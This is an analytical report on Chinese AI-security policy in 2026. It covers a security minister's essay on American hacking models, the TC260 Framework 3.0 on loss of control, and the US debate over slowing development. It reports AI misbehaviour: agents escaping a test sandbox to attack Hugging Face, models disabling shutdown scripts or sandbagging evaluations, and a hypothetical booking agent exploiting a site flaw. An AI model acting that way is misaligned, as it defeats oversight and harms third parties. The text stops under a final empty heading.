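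Chen certainly knew the term "technological loss of control" (技术失控). Xi had listed it, along with failures of ethics and misuse of data, among the new risks he told officials to prepare for at a Politburo study session early in 2026. *智启新潮护安澜* (2026; roughly, "Wisdom sets the new tide in motion and keeps the waters calm"), a long overview of China's cybersecurity work in the same magazine that carried Chen's essay, quotes Xi's remarks. Xi named no country or model, so an official who repeats his phrase is not accusing an American company of anything.

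The overview, which was in circulation by 15 September, treats the subject quite differently from Chen. Near the start it gives two examples of the dangers of AI, both involving OpenAI. One is the Hugging Face break-in, which it blames on OpenAI's "internal out-of-control GPT-5.6 Sol model", using the word *shikong* for "out-of-control". The other is from August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would slow down part of its work on a model called Astra, which may have reached the "critical" safety threshold in the company's internal evaluation.

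Nearly three weeks after the fuller August reports, the magazine repeated the ministry's mistake of blaming GPT-5.6 Sol alone. It also praised the Chinese model GLM-5.2 more strongly than the ministry had, saying it had "resolved the crisis" (化解危机).

Within a few days, one official magazine published a minister's warning about American hacking tools and an editorial overview that described an American model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as out of control. The overview treats the runaway model as a cybersecurity problem, which is reasonable because the model broke into another company's servers. Chen discussed Mythos and other models for a different reason, but anyone who reads the two articles together could easily and wrongly conclude that Beijing had called Mythos uncontrollable.

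English-language headlines mostly avoided this. Stan's headline calls the two models "a cyber threat", and Martin's calls the essay a "cyber threat warning". In China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), "control" applies to the risks, though a less careful reader might misread it. Chen's Chinese phrase, in the opening that Caixin published, is *anquan fengxian fangzhi tixi* (安全风险防治体系), a system for preventing and dealing with security risks. Chinese officials also use *fangzhi* for floods and diseases. China Daily's subheading is about laws that lag behind technology rather than about American models.

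We can only guess why Chen left out GPT-5.6 Sol's attack on an American company, his ministry's best story. One possible reason is that nearly all the risks he describes involve harm to China, usually from a foreign enemy. Another is that his ministry's job is counter-intelligence. It has much less to offer when no foreign power controls a system and the system acts only to raise its test score.

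### How well the cyber warning holds up

Western governments had already said much the same as Chen, who claimed that AI reduces the skill and cost of hacking. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued its own warning about AI and cyberattacks. Chen's claim is therefore not just Chinese propaganda against American companies, because the United States had good reason to play down the danger of its own industry's products if it thought the danger was imaginary.

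The developers' own results also support Chen's main point. Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws, which fits his phrase "in bulk", and its attack on the Linux kernel is almost exactly what he means by linking routes of attack.

"Fully automated" overstates this evidence, because in these examples people decided what the models should look at and gave them the computers to do it. An attack on a real power company also involves getting past defenders who may notice. The July break-in, which Chen didn't mention, is better evidence for his phrase than either model he named, because the agents chose a real target themselves and divided up the work.

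The figures on actual attacks are also less alarming than the essay. Reports of vulnerabilities had risen sharply, but attacks had not risen in proportion. One reason may be that many users of these tools are defenders, and the flaws they find and repair add to the vulnerability count while leaving attackers fewer to exploit. Attackers also didn't need thousands of new flaws, because many organisations leave old ones open for years. Attacks may catch up later as more people gain access to capable models, and some intrusions take months to discover. But Chen's claim that cyber conflict has already "entered" its new stage was premature with respect to attacks.

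Chen's choice of examples is also open to objection because Americans do not appear to be the only ones with the new hacking tools. According to press reports in June, a model from Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, matched Mythos on some vulnerability-finding tasks. Finding a flaw is easier than writing an exploit for it, so a model that matches Mythos at the first task could still be far behind at the second. Anthropic had also found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the demonstration that led Washington to suspend Fable 5.

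If Chen is worried that attacks are becoming easier, his paragraph should also cover Chinese models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which is open-weight. American models may be better, but they can be harder to get. A gang that wanted to attack a Chinese hospital would have to get past Anthropic's vetting to use Mythos, but could install an open-weight model the same day.

Chen has a better reason to single out American models if he is worried about states. American companies could use Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, but Chinese companies could not. When Mythos finds a flaw in widely used software such as Linux, Chinese users also benefit from the repair, but only after the maintainers publish it and someone installs it. Anthropic's partners do not check software used only in China, and a foreign government with access to a similar model could take its time looking for flaws in it. Chen does not make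 this argument in detail, but it is probably the most serious form of his concern.

### What Chen left out

The essay's six risks include foreign spies, hackers and monopolists, but not Chinese hackers. Western governments have for years accused Beijing of large hacking operations. In February 2024, American agencies and their partners said that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon had broken into communications, energy, transport and water systems in the United States, and had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. They believed it was preparing to disrupt those systems in a crisis. Chen describes the same danger, but with China as the target.

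These accusations already involved AI. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. In September 2026, days before Chen's essay, Anthropic published its report on the Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to hunt for flaws.

The September case is weaker evidence against the Chinese state than the 2025 case. The two operators Anthropic identified were undergraduates. China's security agencies do recruit from universities and hacking competitions, but being a student in Hunan does not prove a link to them. The case does show that an American model was useful to a small group of Chinese speakers looking for flaws, even though it had safeguards and Anthropic does not offer it in China. This strongly supports Chen's claim about falling costs. He may not have known about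 the report when he finished the essay, and even if he did, a Chinese security minister was unlikely to choose it as an example.

Beijing usually responds to such accusations by saying that China opposes all forms of hacking, is itself a major victim and has seen no proof. It has also dismissed the Volt Typhoon findings as an American invention. Outsiders cannot check all of the evidence because companies and intelligence agencies keep some of it secret. But several governments and companies have independently reached similar conclusions over many years, and Beijing barely addresses their technical findings when it issues a general denial.

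Chen's ministry, the MSS, also has an interest in vulnerabilities. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report a newly discovered flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The MSS runs one of the country's national vulnerability databases, and foreign researchers have long suspected that it holds back some of the more useful flaws for its own operations. A model that finds many flaws would be as valuable to the MSS as to the American officers Chen worries about.

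Chen also omits that both companies vet users and that their programmes are meant for defence. Those facts would not have removed his worry, since a Chinese official cannot check what the vetted users do. But they make it less accurate to describe these two models as tools anyone can use than it would be for some others.

### Why he wrote it

Chen writes for this publisher fairly often, although Stan calls the essay "a rare official article". Jiang (2025), in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*, reported on an article of his in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine on 16 September 2025. Liu, in *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*, described another in the administration's official journal. The 2026 essay came out the day before National Cybersecurity Week opened, when the magazine would naturally print an article by the security minister.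 The date alone is therefore weak evidence that Chen was reacting to a particular American product or event.

Much of the content is also familiar. In the article that Liu covered, Chen warned of attacks on transport, energy, finance and communications, of leaked data and of "cognitive warfare" with AI, and called online rumours the most common hazard. In 2025, according to Jiang, he wrote that the greatest external risk to China's cybersecurity came from countries that suppressed its technology industry, formed alliances against it and monopolised the rules. That complaint is fourth on his 2026 list, which doesn't necessarily mean he now thinks it less important, because the earlier article was about cybersecurity and this one is about AI. The new part is that he names two models and lists them ahead of that complaint.

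In April, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Chen had published another list of six in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. It covered threats to China in general, which Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) summarises as foreign-backed subversion, coercion by a dominant power, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. Chen named two products in September, where the April list had described technology as a contest between states, perhaps because five months of publicity about Mythos had made the name useful for getting officials' attention.

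Trivium China thought that the war with Iran had "freaked Beijing out", and pointed to the remarks in Chen's April essay about energy crises, strategic straits and financial shocks. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) focused on the essay's military part and saw in it a fear that AI could change the balance of power with the United States. Both readings also suit the September essay, because Chen again uses the Iran conflict as his example of AI in war. On this view, the American models worry him mostly as part of American power. He would care little whether they obey their operators, and a model that obeyed the Pentagon perfectly might worry him most.

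Cowhig's introduction to the translation emphasizes ideology. It says little about hacking and concentrates on networks that could threaten the Party's leadership by producing persuasive, human-sounding arguments at industrial scale. He adds that China still plans to advance on all fronts with AI, citing the "AI Plus" initiative, a 2025 government plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. This is a useful correction to headlines about a threat, because Chen was not asking China to use less AI. His eight points from Xi would make no sense if he were.

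The ministry's role probably also influenced Chen's framing. An essay on the MSS's history and work in the journal China Leadership Monitor describes it as a critical actor in carrying out Xi's security vision. Under Xi, counter-espionage and related "political security" tasks have become prominent in Chinese public life. The ministry also watches dissidents and religious and ethnic minorities, perhaps because leaders believe that foreigners support them. A minister with that job will tend to suspect foreign involvement in the dangers of a new technology. He also has a bureaucratic reason to do so, because his ministry is responsible for AI threats from foreign enemies, while regulators handle AI that mainly threatens consumers.

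These explanations are compatible, and nobody outside the leadership can say which mattered most. The order of Chen's list supports the ideological reading, since he put subversion first in April and political security first in September. The military and technological reading better explains why he named American models at all, since a Chinese chatbot can write rumours as easily as Mythos can.

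## What Framework 3.0 says about loss of control

Chen did not include loss of control among his six risks, but TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released the next day, has it in the title of one of its five guiding principles. The framework describes models that have already broken out of test environments and resisted being switched off. It has separate sections on agents and robots, and focuses much less than Chen on whose models are dangerous.

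### Who wrote it and what force it has

TC260 released the framework in Jinan on 14 September, at the opening ceremony of National Cybersecurity Week, an annual public-awareness campaign. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes it to "the Chinese government", which makes it sound more binding than it is.

The official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"), says that TC260 organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance. It names two of the drafting bodies, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the Data and Technology Support Centre. Both belong to the CAC, so the regulator's staff did at least some of the writing. Other research institutes and companies also helped. The framework's Chinese text is 48 pages long and an English version follows in the same file, so TC260 evidently wanted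 foreigners to read it.

Developers are not legally required to follow the framework. But Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators can use it as a "yardstick" (标尺) when they supervise companies (CCTV News, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, "AI safety governance, upgraded again!", 2026). Wen added that companies that follow it will earn more trust from users, though this is probably the weaker incentive, since few users will check whether a company does.

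The framework also gives companies early notice of what may become compulsory. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, thought version 2.0 might indicate upcoming technical standards and possibly regulations. So far, standards have come faster than regulations. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Beijing-based Concordia AI, reported that TC260 followed version 2.0 with guidelines on emergency response, while a revision of the law around the same time gave AI developers no new binding duties.

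### How the framework sorts risks

TC260 describes its method as "risk classification, technical response, comprehensive governance" (风险分类、技术应对、综合治理). The drafters first sort the risks by where they come from:

- Inherent risks come from flaws in the model, its algorithms, its training data or the hardware and software it runs on.
- Application risks arise when people put AI to use. They include deliberate misuse, but also accidents with agents and robots.
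- Secondary risks are the effects on society, the environment and ethics. The possibility that AI escapes human control altogether is in this class.

The chapter on technical responses has the same three divisions, so a company that has identified a risk can look up the measures for that class. The governance chapter covers measures that no single company can take, such as setting national policy and running regulatory "sandboxes", in which developers can test new products under supervision. These are different from the kind of sandbox that OpenAI's agents escaped from. Another chapter has separate guidelines for model developers, for those who build and deploy applications, for those who run them, and for users.

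TC260 also wants companies to grade each risk by the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use, and match the precautions to the grade. An agent that recommends films to a few hundred people needs much less supervision than one that controls a chemical plant.

Most of the framework is about ordinary problems that any software company would recognise, such as invented answers, biased data and leaked personal information, although it has drawn headlines about loss of control.

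### What counts as loss of control

The principle is called "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). It singles out "agent behaviour out of control" (智能体行为失控) as a prominent risk and sets the goal of keeping AI under human control at all times, but it does not define *shikong* ("loss of control"). *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. In ordinary Chinese, according to the glossary, it can mean that something stops working by the rules or as people wish, or that people can no longer steer it.

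Framework 3.0 uses "loss of control" for very different risks. In the section on robots, it means that a single machine in an automated warehouse or a drone fleet may go out of control and set off a chain of accidents. In the introduction to the risk chapter, it means that AI as a whole may escape human control. More broadly still, the preface says that AI systems have begun to improve themselves and that the speed and direction of the technology might exceed what people can foresee and manage. A measure that helps with a malfunctioning machine may be useless against the loss of human control over AI as a whole, and vice versa.

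Framework 3.0 describes loss of control most precisely among the inherent risks, under the heading "behaviour deviates from expectations" (行为偏离预期). To finish a task, a model may break rules, take system privileges and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. It may also deceive its testers, hide its capabilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 adds that such behaviour tests people's ability to control and interrupt the system. This is close to the usual meaning of loss of control, although neither this item nor the box that illustrates it contains the word *shikong*.

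The box gives three examples, which TC260 attributes to "industry reports". Some models refused to stop when told to, and changed or disabled their shutdown script. Some detected that they were in a test and did worse on purpose, or concealed what they had done, to get a better evaluation. To raise their scores, others used flaws or faulty settings in their test environment to break out and enter real outside systems.

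The last example fits the Hugging Face break-in, including the motive. The shutdown example resembles published experiments from 2025 with OpenAI's o3 model, in which researchers set up the situation to see what the model would do. These are different kinds of evidence, because the experiments show that a model can resist shutdown under certain conditions, while the break-in harmed a company that had no part in the test. TC260 gives no dates, names or rates for any of its examples, so the framework alone doesn't show how often such things happen.

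### Agents, robots and attacks that nobody ordered

Agents and robots have their own headings among the application risks. Wen explained this to CCTV by saying that people used to carry their real-world activities onto the internet, but an agent's online actions can now affect the physical world.

TC260 lists problems with agents' identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, memory, and the tools they use. Many of these involve an outside attacker, who might steal an agent's login, plant false information in its memory or hijack its goal. An agent can also misread its instructions or stray from its task without an attacker's involvement, and only these cases count as runaway behavior.

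The robot section is about "embodied AI" (具身智能), meaning AI that controls a physical machine. A robot may misjudge its surroundings because of poor light, a deliberately misleading signal or something the underlying model makes up, and may then injure somebody, for instance in a factory or an operating theatre. Framework 3.0 also includes emotional dependence on companion robots, which is a real concern but hardly loss of control in the sense used for agents.

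Under a separate heading on cybersecurity, TC260 distinguishes hackers who use AI from AI that starts hacking by itself. The first item describes attackers who need far less skill because they can give a model orders in plain language. Another describes an agent with a legitimate task that breaks the rules, forms the intention to attack on its own and carries out the attack. TC260 says that, in a serious case, this could cause a widespread incident without warning. Chen's passage on Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber fits the first item, while the ministry's August notice on GPT-5.6 Sol fits the other.

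Framework 3.0 also gives a better explanation than the ministry did of why an agent might start an attack. In August the ministry had put much of the blame on closed models. Framework 3.0 says the danger arises when an agent can use networks, run programs and change files while the limits on its behaviour, its isolation and the live monitoring are all too weak. OpenAI later admitted that the monitoring software was not running during its own test, which fits this explanation.

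The framework treats closed and open models more even-handedly than either of the ministry's texts does. It criticises closed models because the developer alone designs their safeguards, outsiders can hardly audit them, users cannot adjust them, and they are poor at judging context. Hugging Face ran into this last problem when American models refused to help it analyse the attack. But the framework also says that people can remove or weaken the safeguards of an open model, and that no developer can repair every copy at once. Most of China's leading models are open, so this criticism applies to them too.

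State television's presenter said the framework also draws "red lines" for downloading and using open-source models, according to a longer text of the interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Asked whether such rules would hold back innovation, Wen replied that the precautions should increase or decrease with the risk.

### What the framework asks of companies and officials

Under the principle on loss of control, the state is to build up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Companies have to do most of the daily work. According to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What version 3.0 of the framework focuses on"), they should build safety requirements into a product from design to withdrawal, and be able to detect, locate and deal with problems. Industry bodies are to collect case studies, pass on incident reports and help write standards.

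Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told CCTV about three layers of checks, in which a company assesses itself, an outside body verifies the result, and regulators carry out spot checks. These should catch a careless company, but they are less useful against a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them, because it could pass all three. TC260 acknowledges this problem in its box on unexpected behaviour, which warns that evaluations may stop being reliable. Li also said that testers should keep changing the content and settings of their tests. This helps, but OpenAI's agents worked out a good deal about their test by reading the published paper on it.

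China does not yet have the full capacity to do all this. Wang Zhiwei, who works for one of the drafting bodies as a division head at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, told CCTV that China lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails. The guardrails matter most for loss of control.

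Framework 3.0 covers agents in the most detail. An appendix on managing their risks takes up nine of the Chinese version's 48 pages, more than the chapter on technical responses.

### An example: a freight-booking agent

Suppose an exporter in Ningbo sets up an agent to book space on container ships. The agent reads the company's orders, logs in to the shipping lines' websites, compares prices and pays deposits. An employee tells it to book space for 20 containers by the next day, but one shipping line allows each customer only five.

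The agent could report that it can't finish the job. It could also register three more accounts under invented company names, or find a flaw in the booking site that lets it remove the limit. Nobody asked for that, and the task was legitimate. If the agent exploits the flaw, that is what TC260 means by an autonomous cyberattack. It would be misuse if the employee had told the agent to break into the site, and hijacking if a rival had hidden instructions in a web page that the agent read. The shipping line would suffer much the same damage in all three cases, but only in the autonomous attack would the AI system have exceeded its limits with nobody else directing it.

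Under the grading principle, the exporter would have to consider that the agent spends money, works on other companies' systems and acts without needing approval for each step. The agent should therefore rate well above a chatbot that answers questions about delivery times. A pilot with one shipping line would presumably rate lower than a system making thousands of bookings a day.

Responsibility is split among several people. The developer of the underlying model should have tested whether it breaks rules to finish a task. The team that builds the agent decides what it can access, and could give it one account per shipping line, a spending limit and no ability to run its own code. Whoever runs the agent needs a record of its actions and a way to stop it that the agent can't alter. The employee should know that "by tomorrow, whatever it takes" is a bad instruction. These precautions are illustrations,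 but they follow from the risks TC260 lists and from its demand that companies be able to find and handle faults.

The exporter might not have to show any of this to a regulator before launch. The security review and registration that Martin mentions are for AI services open to the public, and this agent works only for its owner. If the agent broke into a booking site, ordinary law on hacking and damages would apply whether or not the exporter had followed the framework. A court or regulator could still use the framework to judge whether the exporter had been careful, and Wen's yardstick might matter most in that situation.

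### What changed from version 1.0 to version 3.0

| Version | Released | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | A future danger: AI might become autonomous and try to seize control from humans |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | A new guiding principle on preventing loss of control, and a list of basic rules for trustworthy AI |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | The principle now singles out agents; reported cases of models escaping tests and resisting shutdown; separate sections on agents and robots |

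TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was meant to put the Global AI Governance Initiative into practice. It divided risks into only two categories, inherent and application, as China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) describes, and loss of control was one item among many. That item described the risk that AI might some day obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take power from people. It gave developers little to act on, because no one knew how to test for self-awareness.

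Version 2.0 turned concern about loss of control into a principle. China Daily quoted Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who called this a "major leap" because the aim was now to keep the technology under human control rather than simply to prevent risks. The new rules for trustworthy AI put human control first, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

Not all Chinese specialists thought loss of control was urgent. According to AI Safety in China, a few months after version 2.0, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon. The think tank was assessing more advanced AI than the agents in Framework 3.0, so the two documents do not flatly contradict each other. But the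 incidents in the summer of 2026 involved models that already existed.

The biggest change in version 3.0 is the move from speculation to reported cases. In 2024, the framework described AI taking outside resources without permission as part of a distant-future scenario. The 2026 version lists it among ordinary model defects, a few lines below invented answers. That item doesn't mention self-awareness, which is an improvement because an agent doesn't need to be conscious to break into a server.

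The principle also has some new wording, which comes from Xi. In July 2026 he called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", as translated in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI. TC260 lists the same four items in the same order, then continues, as Xi did, with strengthening the line of security and preventing abuse. Xi had already used some of this language at a Politburo session in April 2025. The drafters were following the leader's language, so the phrase is weak evidence of which measures they themselves thought would work.

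### The CAC's five risks of 1 September

Two weeks before the framework came out, the CAC gave a press conference about the coming Cybersecurity Week. Wang Lihong, deputy head of its cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five AI risks. Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) ("CAC: AI currently faces five main security risks and challenges") has them in full:

1. AI has built-in technical weaknesses. Its reasoning is opaque, small disturbances can produce wrong answers, and biased data can lead to discrimination.
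2. More capable models have overturned the old approach to security, and "extreme loss-of-control risk" (极端失控风险) has appeared.
3. Agents now act instead of just answering. Those with deep access to a computer, such as OpenClaw, can become tools for attackers and spies.
4. People misuse AI to spread illegal or false content and to enter risky fields such as biology and genetics. AI is also reducing demand for some kinds of labour.
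5. Some countries practise "technological hegemony" through export controls, false test reports about other countries' models and the spread of their own values in training data.

Loss of control was second on the list. Wang said that several technology giants had recently disclosed incidents in which their models went out of control during safety tests, got around their sandboxes and attacked real systems. Wang named no company, but the known cases came from American companies, and the ministry had already told the Chinese public about OpenAI.

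Wang also grouped this with some advanced models' ability to find vulnerabilities, which makes attacks easier for people. The two are related because a model that is good at finding flaws can do more damage if it escapes. But a listener could easily have concluded that a powerful hacking tool is already out of control. The framework avoids this confusion by listing human attackers and self-directed agents separately.

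Concordia AI highlighted loss of control in the headline of its report on the briefing, along with the risk that AI could help people misuse biology. Anyone who followed the CAC would have expected loss of control to come up again in Jinan.

### Was the framework coordinated with Chen's essay?

TC260 names no foreign country, company or model in Framework 3.0's preface, principles or accounts of runaway models, agents, robots and cyberattacks. It comes closest in a complaint about trade, unrelated to loss of control, that "some countries" (个别国家) use technological monopoly and export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. Chinese officials usually mean the United States by this phrase.

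Chen, by contrast, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber and did not mention loss of control. This is partly because a minister can get attention by naming a famous product, while a standards committee wants guidance that will still be useful when that product is obsolete. The framework is also addressed in practice to Chinese developers, because the CAC regulates them. Its guidance to them on preventing loss of control implies that TC260 does not think the risk is limited to American models.

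The best evidence for coordination is that the CAC's magazine printed the essay and CAC staff helped write the framework, so some CAC officials must have known that both were coming. The MSS may also have seen drafts, because an evaluation centre it runs has long taken part in TC260's work. Both texts include the point that AI makes hacking easier for people with little skill, though by September 2026 that view was common in Western capitals too.

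The timing is weak evidence, because TC260 has released every version during Cybersecurity Week. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* records this for 2024, and Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) records it for 2025. Chen's article on cyberthreats appeared in the news on 16 September 2025, one day after version 2.0 came out. A framework release and news about cyberthreats had therefore coincided a year earlier, before Mythos or GPT-5.5-Cyber existed.

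Xinhua's release notice ties versions 1.0 and 2.0 to the Global AI Governance Initiative and describes version 3.0 as a response to new trends in AI and new problems in governing it. The notice does not mention the essay or the ministry.

Wang's briefing and the framework, which come from the same office, both describe AI as moving from "answering questions" (回答问题) to "executing tasks" (执行任务), and both discuss models that broke out of tests and attacked real systems. Chen did not use the break-out at OpenAI, which would have been the obvious example to share if his ministry and TC260 had planned a joint warning about American models. More likely, the CAC planned a week of publicity and the security minister contributed his usual article.

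## China's call for global rules and its refusal to slow development

In September 2026 Beijing wanted common international rules for AI, with a bigger say for poorer countries. It also wanted an end to American restrictions on chips and software. It did not ask anyone to develop AI more slowly. When American executives called for a slowdown, the Foreign Ministry complained of fearmongering, and state media called the idea a plot to hold China back.

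### The principles of 2023

China's call for global rules dates to October 2023, when the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* set out what China wanted from other governments. The initiative is a short list of principles with no deadlines or means of enforcement.

Most governments could agree to much of the text, which calls on countries to test AI systems according to their risk, protect personal data, avoid discrimination and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Other passages are plainly about the United States, though they don't name it. China says every country, whatever its size or political system, should have the same right to build AI and benefit from it. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and the use of monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply chain. China made these complaints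 a year after Washington first imposed broad controls on advanced chip exports to the country.

The initiative also calls for open-source AI and more influence for developing countries, and supports discussions at the United Nations on a new international institution. Countries would decide by consensus, move gradually and respect each other's different policies. Requiring consensus would probably let any large country, including China, block a rule it disliked. None of the principles limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

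### What Framework 3.0 asks of other countries

TC260 devotes one of Framework 3.0's five guiding principles to openness and cooperation. It wants countries to coordinate their development strategies, rules and technical standards, and to agree on a global governance framework soon. It names the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July, as a place to do this. In the principle on loss of control, TC260 also calls for international consensus.

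The document also includes a promise to "actively study" shared guidelines for "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险) from AI, but not to accept them. Foreign safety researchers will probably find this the most interesting international provision, because neither Beijing nor Washington gains from a catastrophe.

The same paragraph calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing risks the "starting point and end point" (出发点和落脚点) of the work. Chinese official documents often name more than one top priority, so the phrase about innovation is weak evidence on its own, but it makes the framework hard to read as a case for slowing development.

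TC260's framework includes a complaint about export controls in its list of safety risks, alongside faulty hardware and insecure components. The wording repeats the 2023 initiative's complaint about supply chains almost word for word. The entry makes a diplomatic point, and a Chinese developer who consults the framework for practical advice can do little about export controls except buy Chinese chips.

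In the cybersecurity section, TC260 writes that AI is developing unevenly and that this upsets the balance of security capabilities between those with AI and those without it. Hospitals in a small, poorer country, for example, may face automated attacks long before the country can afford automated defences. Li Yangchun, from one of the drafting bodies, told CCTV News that China stresses multilateral cooperation and helping countries of the "Global South" (broadly, the developing world) build up their own AI. Li called the Chinese approach a practical reference for governing AI safety worldwide.

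Officials had presented the previous version similarly. In 2025, China Daily quoted a news release that said version 2.0 would support cooperation under multilateral mechanisms and help share the technology's benefits worldwide.

### Xi's proposals and the new organisation in Shanghai

China launched WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Xi gave the keynote speech. WAICO has 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, but the organisation is outside the UN system. This is a change of emphasis from 2023, when China supported talks on an institution within the UN framework.

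The fullest English account of Xi's speech is *China's Threefold Path in Leading Global AI Governance* (Chen Zhimin, 2026), a translated People's Daily article by a vice-president of Fudan University. It describes WAICO as a complement to the UN that is open to all countries. WAICO could well help members share standards and training, but its rules would have much less effect on the most advanced models unless the United States joined, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American.

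Xi said that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo performance. He encouraged open source and called for AI to remain under human control. He also asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", though his own concept of national security covers about twenty fields. The request was evidently aimed at American export controls.

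China also offers practical help. Chen Zhimin writes that thirty countries now have MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI. Since 2024 China has opened AI cooperation centres for the BRICS group of emerging economies, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the countries of South-East Asia, and it plans others for Arab, African and Latin American countries. Some of this work was already in place when Xi put further AI proposals to the BRICS countries in mid-September.

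The security minister ended his essay that same month with a similar appeal, against "hegemonism and technological barriers". The appeal matches the fourth risk on his list, American technology controls, and would have fit in the 2023 initiative.

### How firmly the statements are connected

Some of these connections are documented. TC260 wrote in version 1.0 that it had drawn up the framework to implement the 2023 initiative, and Xinhua repeated this for the first two versions in its release notice. For version 3.0, the evidence is the reused sentence on supply chains and some shared ideas, such as grading risks and "agile governance".

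The link to Xi's July speech is almost as strong. One of his four headings was "strengthening risk-awareness and ensuring that AI is secure and controllable", and the framework's preface uses the same phrase as a guiding principle. TC260 doesn't credit him there, but Chinese officials would know where the phrase comes from.

Outside observers made other connections because the events happened at about the same time. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, puts the minister's essay next to the dismissal of a slowdown. That summarizes the news fairly, but the essay appeared only a day after the American proposal and was presumably finished before it. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) combines the essay, the frameworks and the coming US-China discussions in a few paragraphs, but cites no source connecting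 them and discusses only the 2024 and 2025 versions of the framework.

| Connection | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Framework series and the 2023 initiative | Version 1.0 and the release notice state it; version 3.0 reuses a sentence | Strong |
| Framework 3.0 and WAICO | TC260 names the organisation in a guiding principle | Strong |
| Framework 3.0 and Xi's July speech | Identical phrases, without credit | Fairly strong |
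| Framework 3.0 and help for poorer countries | Li's remarks on state television, and a brief point about uneven development | Moderate |
| The minister's essay and the refusal to slow down | News reports put them together | Weak |
| Framework 3.0 and the US-China talks | They were six days apart | Weak |

The last row is the most relevant to whether Beijing published the framework to prepare for the talks. Xinhua's notice mentions neither the talks nor the United States. The closest link is a remark by the law professor Wen Yuheng, who told state television that "major countries need to build mutual trust" and learn from each other's governance, in China Daily's translation. But Wen was speaking as an academic and could have said the same in any year.

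Chinese negotiators may still have found it useful to arrive in New York with a new document. But TC260 would have released it that week anyway, as it had in 2024 and 2025.

### The American calls for a slowdown

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down so that safety work could catch up. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months if researchers did not agree to slow down, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed similar views. SEJ's *China Pushes Back On Calls For An AI Slowdown* (2026), an extract from a news report, reports that leaders of three top American companies endorsed a plan to "pace" development together.

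Amodei's essay also discussed how to stay ahead of China. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger", but that a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he asked Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wanted action against "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers.

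These requests can be consistent. A company or country that is well ahead can spend a few months on safety without losing its lead, while one that is about to be overtaken will be tempted to skip the tests. Amodei could therefore sincerely believe that chip controls make a slowdown possible. But Beijing sees a plan that would make China give up speed and chips at the same time, leaving it further behind.

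The US government did not want a slowdown either. On Sunday, the day before China rejected the idea, Trump played down the calls for one from American executives and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said on Tuesday that a moratorium would make the country lose its advantage over China. Bessent wanted AI companies held accountable but also thought it important to stay ahead.

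### What the Chinese government said

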